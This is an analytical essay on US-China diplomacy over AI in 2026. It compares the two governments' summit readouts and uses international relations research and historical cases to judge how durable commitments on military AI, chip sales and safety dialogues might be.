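- Some company founders and scientists want to build AGI. Both sides accept this.
- Some ministries and cities fund research that they call AGI. Both sides accept this too, though they disagree about how serious it is.
- The top leaders want China to explore AGI. This was arguable until March 2026 and is now in the plan.
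- The top leaders would put AGI ahead of factory automation and other uses, and would concentrate chips and money on it. Johnson comes close to claiming this, and the sceptics deny it.

Only the last claim is still seriously disputed, and it should matter most to an American official deciding whether the United States is in a race. The public evidence is against it, because the Chinese government has made no concerted move to take control of the country's computing power. A secret project is possible, but party documents would be unlikely to reveal it. ChinaTalk said it would change its judgment if it saw a radical centralisation of resources together with a change in public tone, and the tone has changed a little since then.

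A Chinese analyst could make Johnson's mistake about the United States by reading a national goal into Washington's new official term, "super intelligence". Trump says he prefers the term because "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake, according to Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

### The September and November summits

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. The American account of the results is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which Yonhap quotes. The Chinese account is Xinhua's list of eight results, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

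For the meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, China published a readout in Chinese, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), whose title means "Xi Jinping meets US President Trump", and a shorter one in English, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The main American account of what the presidents agreed on AI is Bessent's interview the next day, so the November comparison is between two texts that officials had checked and one man's spoken remarks.

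| Subject | Chinese account | American account |
|---|---|---|
| September: new talks | The two sides "agree on the establishment of" an "AI Dialogue" | The two countries "established" a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" |
| September: next exchange | "in November 2026" | "by November 2026" |
| September: incidents | A channel "for AI incidents" | A channel "for SI incidents" |
| September: terminology | Nothing about a new term | Both sides agreed to call AI "super intelligence" |
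| November: human control | Xi said both countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control" | Humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes |
| November: military autonomy | Nothing | AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions" |
| November: cooperation | In the Chinese version, Trump called for more cooperation on "super intelligence"; the English version leaves this out | American laboratories must keep their lead |

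The September texts are close enough that officials probably negotiated most of the wording together. The most informative difference is in what they call AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the White House's claim that both sides had agreed to use Trump's term. The White House published its fact sheet late on Friday night in Washington. Xinhua's list, which appeared about ten hours later if its timestamp is in Beijing time, used "AI" throughout. In November the Chinese drafters used Trump's term only when they paraphrased him, and kept "AI" for Xi. Xi may have agreed politely that Americans could call it what they liked, but his officials clearly did not take this as an instruction to change their own vocabulary. Analysts should remember this when the White House reports Chinese agreement on something more important.

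The other differences in September are too small to reveal much. A meeting in October would satisfy "by November" but not "in November". "Established" makes the dialogue sound more finished than "agree on the establishment of", and a White House that wanted to announce achievements had reason to prefer it. Neither text defines an incident, which matters more than either difference in wording.

The November accounts differ in substance. Xi's remark covers all AI but names no particular restriction, while Bessent's covers only military use but describes a promise that a government could break. The Chinese drafters may have left out a military promise because it had not been agreed, because Xi's general remark seemed to cover it, or because the army had not yet approved any wording. Readouts omit a great deal, and this one summarised an hour-long meeting, so a single omission proves little.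 The English version, for example, left out the line about cooperation along with many other things.

Outsiders should therefore treat the military understanding as an American report of a Chinese promise until a Chinese official confirms it. More than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December. A matching sentence about the promise in both countries' accounts of that meeting would be much better evidence than another interview.

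### Trump's doubts about new rules

Trump spoke publicly against restrictions at both summits. On the morning of 24 September he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also," according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Later that day Xi said the two countries had the ability and responsibility to keep AI's development under human control. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) contrasts the two men's remarks.

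Trump has no authority to state China's position, but he may have been at least partly right about it. Xi did not name any rule he wanted, and none of the eight results Xinhua reported limits what either country may build.

On 26 September, the day after Xi's visit ended, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and compared fears about AI to a hoax. He also said of China, "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot," according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). These remarks fit badly with the Chinese readout in November, which says Trump proposed more cooperation on superintelligence. Trump's own words should count for more because the readout is China's paraphrase.

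Reports of Trump's speech in Shenzhen on 19 November differ on what kind of AI regulation he opposed. IANS, working from the notes of White House pool reporters, reports that he opposed "any form of robust regulation". Castillo and Kurtenbach (2026), in *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*, report that he opposed "globalist" efforts to regulate AI. The first version would rule out strict American laws as well as treaties, while the second is mainly an objection to international rules. He may have used both words, or someone may have misheard; a recording could settle the wording. In the same speech, Trump said that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management.

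Trump has been more consistent than he sounds. He opposes anything that would slow American development of AI, and he has said so to both foreigners and Americans. A dialogue, an incident channel and a promise about military decisions would not slow it, so he can accept all three without contradicting himself. His remarks are therefore good evidence that he would currently refuse a limit on training runs, but weak evidence about whether he will keep the promise about military decisions.

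### When words and acts conflict

A government sometimes says one thing while part of it does another. This may be deception, where the leader meant the statement to mislead. It may be poor coordination, where the speaker and the people who acted each followed their instructions, but nobody had compared those instructions. Or it may be loss of control, where subordinates defied the leader. Four kinds of evidence help distinguish these explanations.

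- Timing. Loss of control requires that an order against the act reached the people responsible before they went ahead. If they were following a schedule that somebody approved long before the statement, poor coordination is more likely. Deception becomes more likely if the leader knew about the act when making the statement, and if the statement helped to hide it.
- Correction. A badly coordinated government usually changes either the statement or the act once its officials have compared notes. A deceiver tends to deny the act until somebody produces proof. If the leader has lost control, the act continues after he orders it to stop.
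- Punishment. Leaders rarely punish people for carrying out a deception they ordered, but they have good reason to punish defiance. The trouble with this evidence is that a deceiver can sacrifice a subordinate to look innocent.
- Repetition. Poor coordination should become rarer after an embarrassment. Deception may continue with better concealment, and defiance may continue in the same unit.

The 2007 anti-satellite test looks most like a case of poor coordination, because the general was promoted and the next comparable test was promptly announced.

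Deception and poor coordination can also occur together. In September 1962 the Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, assured Robert Kennedy that the Soviet Union would not put offensive missiles in Cuba. Dobrynin wrote in his memoir, *In Confidence*, that Moscow had not told him about the missiles. An American who correctly judged Dobrynin to be sincere would still have been wrong to infer that Khrushchev was. Officials who negotiate about AI may likewise not know what their own security services are building.

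Before the midterm elections, a commentator named Chen, quoted in Asia Times, argued that Trump was being friendly towards China to win votes and that the policy of containment would become more obvious afterwards. The Commerce Department published its new chip rule thirteen days after the election, which fits Chen's forecast, but other evidence counts against his explanation. Trump had reportedly approved action against chip diversion in May and August, and his commerce secretary had stalled. Trump had also told reporters in September, less than six weeks before the vote, that he meant to keep China behind, which he probably would not have done if he were hiding a plan to contain it.

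In November, two Chinese ministries condemned American chip restrictions while officials were keeping most H200s out of the mainland. Poor coordination is unlikely to explain this, because the commerce ministry reportedly helped to approve the imports and nobody corrected the policy over many months. Deception is not a good description either, because neither ministry had promised to let the chips in.

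The same evidence would help if, in 2027, one of the two armies bought a drone that chose its own targets. A contract signed before November 2026 would suggest that nobody had yet applied the Shenzhen understanding to existing orders. If that country's leader then ordered a stop and deliveries continued, he would be having trouble controlling his army. If he knew about the contract and allowed the next contract to include the same feature while his diplomats denied it, the other government would have good reason to suspect that he had never intended to keep the promise.

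## Whether internal divisions make AI agreements fragile

Even if Trump and Xi both meant what they said in Shenzhen about military AI, the understanding could still fail if a legislature refused to pay for it, an army carried it out badly, or a later leader dropped it. Such risks do make a divided government a poor partner for some agreements, though diplomats often apply that conclusion too broadly. People who can block a deal can sometimes also stop a new leader from scrapping it, so it matters which groups have to consent and when.

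### Bargaining at two tables

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988), an article that most later work builds on, describes an international negotiation as a game that each leader plays at two tables. The leader faces foreign counterparts at one table and, at the other, legislators, agencies, companies and anyone else at home whose cooperation the deal needs. Putnam uses "ratification" for any approval at the home table, from a Senate vote to a labour union's willingness to go along. People at home can only accept or reject what the negotiator brings back, because any change would reopen the talks. Putnam calls the set of deals they would accept the "win-set".

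Suppose two countries are negotiating a limit on AI training, scored for strictness from 0 (no limit) to 10 (a complete halt). The first country would accept anything from 4 to 9 and the second anything from 0 to 6, so they can agree on a limit from 4 to 6. Then the second country's industry ministry, which will accept only 0 to 3, gains a veto. The country's win-set, the range of deals that everyone with a veto would accept, shrinks to 0–3 and no longer overlaps with the first country's range. Neither leader has changed their mind, but an outsider who treated the second country as a single actor might conclude that it had been negotiating in bad faith.

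A win-set also depends on what people at home think they would lose without a deal. If they expect to lose little, they can reject most offers. Americans who share Trump's view that their country is far ahead in AI will see little harm in having no agreement. The American win-set for a training limit is therefore probably small now, though a serious accident could enlarge it quickly.

Internal divisions can also make a deal possible. At a summit in Bonn in 1978, West Germany promised a fiscal stimulus worth 1 per cent of its national product, Japan promised to aim for 7 per cent growth, and President Carter promised to remove controls on American oil prices. Putnam found that a powerful minority in each government already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding, but could not get it adopted alone. Some American negotiators invited their foreign counterparts to press the American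 government harder. The German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, privately favoured the stimulus but acted reluctant in public. The three governments carried out nearly everything they had promised.

A Chinese or American official who wants stricter testing of frontier models could try to use a foreign demand in the same way. This would be harder than it was in Bonn, because the governments there were allies. An American official who cited Chinese pressure as a reason for testing would probably lose the argument faster than one who didn't.

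Putnam's other example of helpful division, a numerical one, also applies to AI. Suppose 45 per cent of a legislature want a limit on AI training but prefer no deal to a ban on autonomous weapons. Another 45 per cent want the weapons ban but prefer no deal to the training limit. The last 10 per cent would accept either. Each proposal would beat "no deal" with 55 per cent of the vote, so the negotiator can agree to whichever one the other country prefers. If 90 per cent wanted the training limit and rejected the weapons ban, only the training limit could pass.

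Internal divisions can help two countries reach an agreement only when the factions want different things from the other country. If the factions all want the same thing and disagree only about how much to concede for it, hardliners shrink the win-set, the range of agreements that could win approval at home.

### Failing to agree, to ratify or to carry out

Negotiators fail to agree when their win-sets do not overlap, as in the worked example above. If they do reach a deal, somebody at home can still refuse to ratify it. In the 1960s, American trade negotiators promised to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price, but Congress refused. Even an approved deal can fail if the people responsible for carrying it out do not do so.

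Putnam calls it involuntary defection when a leader breaks a promise because people at home would not go along. It helps the other side to know whether a breach was involuntary, because threats will not get a leader votes he lacks. But a leader who has changed his mind has a reason to blame his legislature. Putnam notes that outsiders may not be able to tell the difference, and Stalin's complaints about his Politburo show how effective the excuse can be.

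A deal is more likely to be broken when more groups have to carry it out. Suppose a promise to keep humans in charge of AI weapons depends on a country's army, navy, air force, intelligence service and main AI supplier, and each complies with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The probability that all five comply is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. If the other country also has five such groups, the probability that all ten comply is about 0.35. For one country to have a 90 per cent chance of full compliance, each of its groups would have to comply with probability 0.98.

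Groups that answer to one commander are not independent. In the extreme case, a single order settles what all five do, and there is a 90 per cent chance that the commander issues and enforces it. Compared with five independent groups, the chance that all comply rises from 59 to 90 per cent, but the chance that none complies also rises, from 1 in 100,000 to 10 per cent. An average of 4.5 groups comply in both cases.

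Whether a unified or a divided partner is safer depends on the agreement. If a single breach could be disastrous, as with an AI system connected to nuclear weapons, a partner with one firm chain of command is safer. If the agreement only needs most of a country's laboratories to slow down, independent groups are safer, because they are unlikely to all cheat at once. Armed forces fall somewhere between a single chain of command and a set of independent groups, and the evidence on military compliance suggests that leaders control programmes better than they control individual operations. Companies are closer to independent groups unless a government licenses them.

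### Why a veto can protect a deal

George Tsebelis argued in *Veto Players* (2002) that policy becomes harder to change as more people have to consent and as their aims move further apart. This makes a deal harder to reach but also harder to undo. Suppose the two countries agree on a limit of 5, and one then gets a leader who wants 1. If the leader decides alone, he or she could abandon the limit in a day. If a legislature that insists on at least 4 must also agree, the leader can't lower the limit below 4, which is close to the original deal.

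The argument works only if the people who approved the deal must also approve leaving it, which is doubtful for American treaties. In 1978 President Carter announced, without asking the Senate, that he would end the defence treaty with Taiwan, and the Supreme Court declined to stop him. Laws and budgets are better protection than a treaty, because a president needs Congress to repeal a law. A training limit that Congress wrote into law would still bind American companies if the president lost interest in the agreement, though the president could enforce the law weakly.

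A divided government may also get better terms. Thomas Schelling observed in 1960 that a negotiator who plainly cannot make concessions is in a strong position, an idea that political scientists now call the Schelling conjecture. During the talks over the Panama Canal in the 1970s, the American secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that 67 senators would have to accept the result. In the worked example, the second country prefers weak limits, so it benefits if its legislature would accept only 0 to 5, which shrinks the possible deals from 4–6 to 4–5. But if the legislature would accept only 0 to 3, no deal is possible.

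Leaders who claim to be constrained at home gain leverage only if the other side believes them. Peter Evans, reviewing a set of case studies in *Double-Edged Diplomacy* (1993), found that leaders seldom constrained themselves deliberately and that the tactic seldom worked when they did. Xi would find it especially hard, because few foreigners believe that anyone in China can overrule him. Trump could credibly say that the Senate would reject a treaty, but he could not credibly claim a similar constraint on chip licences, which his own administration grants.

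### When leaders change

Many international agreements outlast the leaders who made them. Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, studied bilateral military alliances between 1919 and 2001. Non-democracies were more likely to end an alliance before its scheduled date when a new leader drew support from different groups in society than the previous leader had. In democracies, such changes had no effect on the probability of early termination.

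The result contradicts the common view that elections make democracies unreliable. Leeds and Mattes (2022), in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, found a similar pattern in United Nations votes and economic sanctions, but not in trade. Both democracies and non-democracies were more likely to change their trade policy when a leader with different supporters took over.

Chip exports are both trade and security policy, so it isn't clear which finding applies to them. American chip policy changed sharply between Biden and Trump and then several times under Trump, so it looks more like trade policy. Promises about military AI look more like an alliance, but an alliance is usually a formal treaty with a text and a set duration, and the Shenzhen understanding has no agreed public text. The finding that democracies keep their alliances is therefore weak evidence that the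 next American president would keep the understanding.

For China, the research suggests that Xi's successor might not keep his promises, a risk that is easy to overlook while Xi is in office. He has led the party since 2012, so his personal promises have lasted unusually long. His successor might depend on different generals and ministries, and no Chinese legislature or court is likely to make that person keep Xi's promises. But if the successor kept the same supporters and most of the same policies, Leeds and colleagues would expect less change.

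### Whether hardliners make safer partners

Richard Nixon's 1972 visit to China gave rise to the saying that only Nixon could go to China, because voters trusted such a firm anti-communist not to give too much away. *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (Mattes and Weeks, 2019) tests this idea with survey experiments. An article for general readers (Mattes and Weeks, 2018) gives the main figures for one of the experiments.

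In a survey in April and May 2017, a representative sample of 1,200 Americans read about an imaginary President Richards in 2027, when relations with China were very tense. Richards was randomly described as a hawk or a dove, and as a Republican or a Democrat. Half of the sample read that he had withdrawn troops from the Arctic and cancelled exercises there, and the other half that he had kept things as they were.

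A conciliatory gesture toward China raised disapproval of a dovish president by 35 percentage points, but of a hawkish president by only 12. When respondents learned that the gesture had failed, both presidents lost approval, the dove more than the hawk. When they learned that China had responded with friendship, the hawk gained approval while the dove still lost some. Respondents were more confident that a hawk's gesture served the national interest, and they saw a conciliatory hawk as a moderate.

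The experiment measures an immediate reaction to a short story about an invented president. Real voters hear opponents attack a deal for months, and most care more about prices than about the Arctic. The experiment also shows only how a president can make a gesture without too much political damage, and does not test whether the next president would honor it. At best, an agreement signed by a hawk starts with less opposition for a successor to exploit.

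Goldfien (2025) argues in *To Agree or Not to Agree* that conciliation works differently where leaders do not face voters, because a dove there is free to pursue peace. Foreign governments also like dealing with a leader who is eager to cooperate, so the best pairing for ending a rivalry would be a democratic hawk and an autocratic dove. The two such pairs Goldfien examines both fit: Ronald Reagan with Mikhail Gorbachev, and Israel's Menachem Begin with Egypt's Anwar Sadat. But Goldfien chose only successes with this pairing, so the cases can't show how often it fails or how often other pairings succeed.

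Trump is known as a hawk on trade with China and has compared fears about AI to a hoax. If he accepted a limit on AI, American voters might reasonably conclude that the limit was necessary. But unlike Gorbachev, Xi has given little sign of wanting to make large concessions, so Goldfien's theory gives less reason for optimism about Beijing.

### Spoilers

Some groups try to wreck an agreement because they expect to lose by it. Stephen Stedman called them spoilers in *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes* (1997), a study of civil wars. He described three types and recommended matching the response to the type. Limited spoilers want something specific, greedy spoilers demand more when they see a chance, and total spoilers want all the power and will not compromise. Money and political recognition helped bring the rebel movement Renamo into Mozambique's peace process, but similar leniency failed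 in Angola with Jonas Savimbi, who went back to war after losing the 1992 election.

Andrew Kydd and Barbara Walter explained in *Sabotaging the Peace* (2002) why extremists can wreck a peace agreement even when most people on both sides want peace. An attack makes the other side wonder whether the moderate leader it signed with is unable to stop the extremists or secretly unwilling. The attack does the most damage when the other side thinks the leader was strong enough to prevent it. In figures they cite for 14 peace agreements signed between 1988 and 1998, governments and rebels carried out one of the four that were followed by terrorism and six of the other ten. That is too few agreements to rule out chance.

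Their argument implies, awkwardly for China, that Xi's reputation for total control would help a spoiler inside the Chinese state. Suppose a Chinese hacking unit steals a model's weights from an American laboratory a week before the two governments sign an agreement on AI. Officials in Washington who believe that nothing happens in China without Xi's approval will see a betrayal. An American spoiler would do somewhat less damage, since Beijing has watched Trump's cabinet quarrel in public, although Chinese officials may also dismiss the quarrels as staged.

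A moderate leader can reduce this risk before signing by compensating the groups likely to lose from the agreement. For example, a president could promise the new drone command money for weapons that still have a human operator. The leader can also tell the other side in advance which groups might cause trouble, which is embarrassing but makes a later explanation more believable. After an incident, handing over records and punishing those responsible would be more convincing than a denial. The other leader can help by agreeing beforehand to wait a fixed number of days for an explanation.

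These measures have drawbacks. A greedy spoiler paid to stay quiet may ask for more. A leader who admits to weak control invites the other side to demand inspections or decide an agreement is not worth having.

### The 1994 Agreed Framework with North Korea

On 21 October 1994 the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea would freeze its plutonium reactor and fuel-processing plant at Yongbyon under international inspection. In return, the United States would supply 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year and organise the construction of two light-water reactors, which are harder to use for making weapons, by a target date of 2003. Both governments would also move towards normal relations. President Clinton did not submit the agreement to the Senate as a treaty.

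Less than three weeks later, the Republicans won both houses of Congress for the first time in four decades. Many of them thought the deal rewarded blackmail. They did not cancel it, but they made funding for the fuel oil uncertain, and deliveries often arrived late. The reactors also fell years behind schedule, and workers did not pour the first concrete until August 2002. Congress was only part of the cause, because disputes with North Korea and among the countries paying for the reactors also delayed the work.

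In March 2001 Colin Powell, the secretary of state, said that President George W. Bush would continue Clinton's approach to North Korea. The White House contradicted him the next day. In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, a second route to a bomb. John Bolton, then the State Department's under secretary for arms control, later wrote that this intelligence was "the hammer I had been looking for to shatter the Agreed Framework". The fuel shipments stopped that winter. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

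American divisions weakened the 1994 Agreed Framework with North Korea, but they do not fully explain its collapse. North Korea was enriching uranium, or at least buying what it needed to do so, while its plutonium program was still frozen. It may have started because the Americans were late in delivering what they had promised, or because it never meant to give up the bomb. The freeze lasted eight years, through a hostile Congress and nearly two years of a hostile administration. The deal also survived a change of leader in North Korea, since Kim Il Sung died three months before the signing and his son went ahead with it.

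### The 2015 Iran nuclear deal

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit its uranium enrichment and accept closer inspection in return for relief from sanctions. President Barack Obama could not have won the 67 Senate votes needed for a treaty, so he made a political agreement instead. A law gave Congress a chance to reject it, but in September opponents had 58 votes in the Senate, two short of the 60 needed to force a vote.

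Everyone involved knew that the deal might not survive a change of president. In March, 47 Republican senators had told Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke it "with the stroke of a pen". Trump withdrew in May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran stayed within them for about another year, then began to exceed them.

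Putnam's framework explains this. Obama got the Iran deal by not making it a treaty, which the Senate could have blocked, and the same choice let his successor leave without anyone's approval. The deal was also less valuable while it lasted because people expected it to fail. Many foreign banks stayed away from Iran because they feared that American sanctions would return, so Iranian moderates had less to show for their concessions.

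One incident shows how moderates can limit the harm from hardliners. On 12 January 2016, four days before sanctions relief under the nuclear deal began, Iran's Revolutionary Guards captured ten American sailors whose boats had entered Iranian waters. The Guards had opposed much of the diplomacy, and American critics of the deal demanded a response. The two foreign ministers, who had spent years negotiating with each other, spoke by phone several times, and Iran released the sailors the next day. The Guards may have been only defending the coast, with no wish to wreck the deal, but the quick release meant that American officials did not have to decide whether that was so.

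Both agreements broke down after the American presidency passed to the other party, which looks inconsistent with Leeds and colleagues' finding about democracies. The main difference is that neither was a treaty. The Senate approved the 1972 treaty on missile defences by 88 votes to 2 and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles by 93 to 5, and each lasted about thirty years before a president withdrew. That comparison overstates how much treaty status helps, because any agreement that can win the votes of two-thirds of the Senate starts with strong support in both parties. If a president submitted an unpopular AI deal as a treaty, the Senate would probably not approve it.

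### How long the 2026 understandings might last

The AI understandings of 2026 depend on Trump and Xi personally. Ng reported Trump's remark that there would be no trouble while the two of them were in charge, and that describes the situation accurately. Neither legislature has voted on the understandings. The September dialogue is for exchanging views on AI's risks and benefits, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Either leader could stop the dialogue or the incident channel without breaking a law. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and Xi, who has no term limit, will face a party congress in 2027.

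The trade truce, which ends on 10 January 2027, is a more immediate test. Under the truce, reached in South Korea in 2025, Trump agreed to lower tariffs. Xi agreed to act against the chemicals used to make fentanyl, resume soybean purchases and pause export controls on rare earths, the metals that chip and car makers need (Ganglani, 2026, *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*). The two governments extended the truce in September. Scott Kennedy, a China specialist in Washington, told Ganglani that they might negotiate the next extension up to the deadline.

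China has kept its promises unevenly. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that China is on track to buy the soybeans it promised for 2026. But it has delivered only a fraction of the other farm purchases it promised, and rare-earth shipments remain far below their level before the trade war escalated. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, said the Chinese had learned not to fulfil a promise all at once and would do it "step by step".

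Delivering on an agreement in stages may be bad faith, but it is also sensible for a government that doubts whether the other side can deliver. After the Bonn summit, West Germany and Japan completed their parts of the bargain more than six months before Carter acted on oil prices, because they expected him to follow. Delivering in stages limits what a government loses if the other side doesn't follow. Although a promise to keep a human in charge of a weapon is hard to divide into stages, some other AI commitments could be easier. For example, two governments could exchange a few safety test results each month, or open one data centre at a time to visitors.

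Wong (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing in *Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen with little left to trade* that Trump can no longer deliver on technology at all. In 2018, Trump lifted a Commerce Department ban on the Chinese company ZTE at Xi's request. Wong argues that cabinet disputes, Congress and the Nvidia scandal have since reduced what Washington can offer, so a president's assurances no longer reliably bring relief from regulations.

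Wong is right that Beijing should discount such assurances, but the reason is probably that Trump himself can change course. He could have stopped the chip rule that preceded the Shenzhen summit, and he let it go ahead. That looks more like Trump changing his mind than officials overriding him. In 2018, too, he got his way on ZTE even though the Senate voted to restore the penalties on the company. If he keeps this much control over chip policy, he can reverse himself again.

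The new Congress, which Democrats will control, could weaken or strengthen the understandings. Members of both parties are pushing for a harder line on China. During the week of the summit, a senator introduced a bill to revoke China's normal trade status, according to AsiaOne. Trump could veto such a bill. A spending ban would be harder to stop, because Congress can attach it to a budget that the president needs. Congress has used spending bans since 2011 to stop NASA from working directly with China without special approval, and it could restrict the AI dialogue the same way.

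Some members of Congress who distrust China also fear advanced AI, as do some who care little about China. This resembles Putnam's example of a divided legislature with room for more than one deal. A limit on the largest training runs might attract votes from both groups if it also bound China, while a looser policy on chip sales could lose both. Nobody has tested this with an actual proposal, and Trump currently opposes any such limit.

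No published account makes the AI understandings conditional on the trade truce, but they could still suffer if it lapsed. A dispute over one subject has disrupted talks on others before. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China cancelled several sets of military talks and suspended climate talks. President Biden had no power to forbid the visit and had said publicly that the military thought it was a bad idea. Chinese leaders might have responded this way to deter future visits, even if they had accepted that Biden could not stop this one.

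### Whose consent each commitment needs

The table covers the commitments made so far, the chip sales that affect them, and a training limit, which does not yet exist.

| Commitment | Whose consent it needs in the United States | Whose consent it needs in China | Main threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over nuclear weapons use | The president | Xi, through the Central Military Commission | Small, since breaking it would cost either leader power |
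| Human involvement in military AI | The president and defence secretary; the services and contractors have to apply it | Xi and the commission; the army has to apply it | The two sides may understand it differently |
| AI dialogue and incident channel | The president; Congress can cut off money | Xi; the ministries and army have to supply informed staff | Either leader can suspend it during another dispute |
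| Sales of advanced chips | The president and Commerce Department; Congress can restrict sales by law | The officials who approve imports | A change of mind in either government |
| A limit on training runs | The president; two-thirds of the senators voting for a treaty, and probably a majority in both houses for a law binding companies | Xi; the ministries have to enforce it on companies | Companies or a secret state project could break it |

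The promise about nuclear weapons should last longest. A training limit would be the hardest to agree on, but if Congress wrote it into American law and Chinese regulators put it into their licensing rules, it might outlast both leaders more easily than the Shenzhen understanding would.

Chinese officials who want that understanding to survive after January 2029 have a reason to explain it to Democrats in Congress now. A senator who has praised it in public would find it a little more awkward to abandon as president. American officials have no opposition party to approach in Beijing, but they could ask for the promise to appear in published Chinese military regulations. A successor to Xi could still change the regulations, but thousands of officers would have read them.

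## Whether internal divisions open more channels for talks

A Chinese diplomat who explained the Shenzhen understanding to Democrats in Congress would be using the same divisions that make American promises fragile. Neither country is a single actor. Dozens of agencies, laboratories and companies in each deal with AI, so a foreigner who gets nowhere with one can try another, though this helps only if someone with authority eventually listens.

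Diplomats classify these contacts by who attends. Officials meet in Track 1 talks, private experts meet in Track 2 talks, and Track 1.5 talks include both.

### What arms controllers achieved

People who share a technical worry can sometimes help each other in ways that diplomats can't. Suppose an American and a Chinese biologist both fear chatbots will help amateurs make pathogens. They can compare test results and draft terms their governments might later adopt. Each can also tell sceptical officials at home that the other country takes the danger seriously, which helps anyone there who already wanted stricter testing.

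In a 1992 article, the political scientist Emanuel Adler traced nuclear arms control to a fairly small group of American strategists and scientists in the late 1950s. They argued that enemies could cooperate to make war less likely, and that missile defences were dangerous because they would push the other side to build more missiles. Adler called the group an "epistemic community", meaning experts who share beliefs about causes and about what policy should achieve. Several members joined or advised the Kennedy administration, and the group's ideas then reached Soviet experts through scientific conferences and official negotiations. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still argued that missile defences would save lives, but in 1972 the two governments signed a treaty limiting them.

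The treaty doesn't prove that the experts changed Soviet minds, since Soviet leaders may have signed it because they feared losing a race in defensive technology. Adler stressed that politicians took up the experts' ideas when those ideas suited them. But the experts had at least worked out terms that both governments could sign when they wanted to.

Matthew Evangelista's book *Unarmed Forces* (1999) is about the scientists and campaigners who dealt with the Soviet Union. In August 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests, but American officials doubted that anyone could verify a ban. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismometers near the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, and American seismologists were working there by July. Yevgeny Velikhov, the physicist who arranged this on the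 Soviet side, advised Gorbachev directly.

The campaigners were free to lobby anyone in Washington. The House of Representatives voted in August 1986 to suspend most American nuclear tests for a year, but its leaders dropped the demand that autumn, and the Reagan administration continued testing.

Evangelista concluded that outsiders find it harder to gain access to a centralised state, but that the state acts faster once they persuade its leaders. Most foreigners can't reach the few people who make decisions, but nobody else can easily block what those people decide. He also found that when Gorbachev opened up the Soviet system, opponents of arms cuts gained access too, and foreign experts had less effect. By this argument, an American scientist who befriends someone close to Xi could achieve more than a Chinese scientist who befriends a senator, but the American is much less likely to make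 that contact.

Velikhov's leader was already looking for a way out of the arms race. Xi has spoken about keeping AI under control, but his government has told leading researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The Soviet cases show that a good contact can speed up a change that a leader is open to, but they give much less reason to think that a contact can change a reluctant leader's mind.

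### Geneva, May 2024

Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 that their governments should discuss AI, and the delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024.

- China sent the foreign ministry, which led, the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST), the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and the party's Central Foreign Affairs Commission.
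- The United States sent the National Security Council and the State Department, which led jointly, and the Commerce Department.

Sheehan takes the Chinese list from China's readout and is less sure that the American list is complete. China's foreign ministry ran the talks through its department for North America and Oceania, which handles relations with Washington. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* infers that China saw the talks largely as a way to steady the relationship, much as it had used climate talks, while the Americans treated them as a national security and technology issue.

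Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results of the Geneva talks modest. The two countries' leaders issued a statement on human control of nuclear weapons later, in November 2024, but no public evidence shows that the talks led to it. Human control had already been US policy since 2022.

The Geneva channel ended when Biden left office. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* blames the use of generalist diplomats who had neither technical skill nor authority over frontier models. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Chinese delegation included the regulator that tests models, and the American one included the department that houses the government's testing centre. The change of president is a simpler explanation, and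 the State Department post whose holder had helped lead the talks disappeared at the same time.

### The dialogue of 2026

More than two years passed without official talks on AI, as Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, points out. They resumed in stages:

- May, Beijing: China announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to start an AI dialogue. The American government did not at first issue a matching statement.
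- 4 September: Reuters reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead AI talks in the middle of the month. A White House official said that no such meeting was planned, according to GDN Online's *US and China gear up for AI safety talks*.
- 20 September, New York: Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng for trade talks, and they also discussed AI, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The subjects included early warnings of threats, as Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports.
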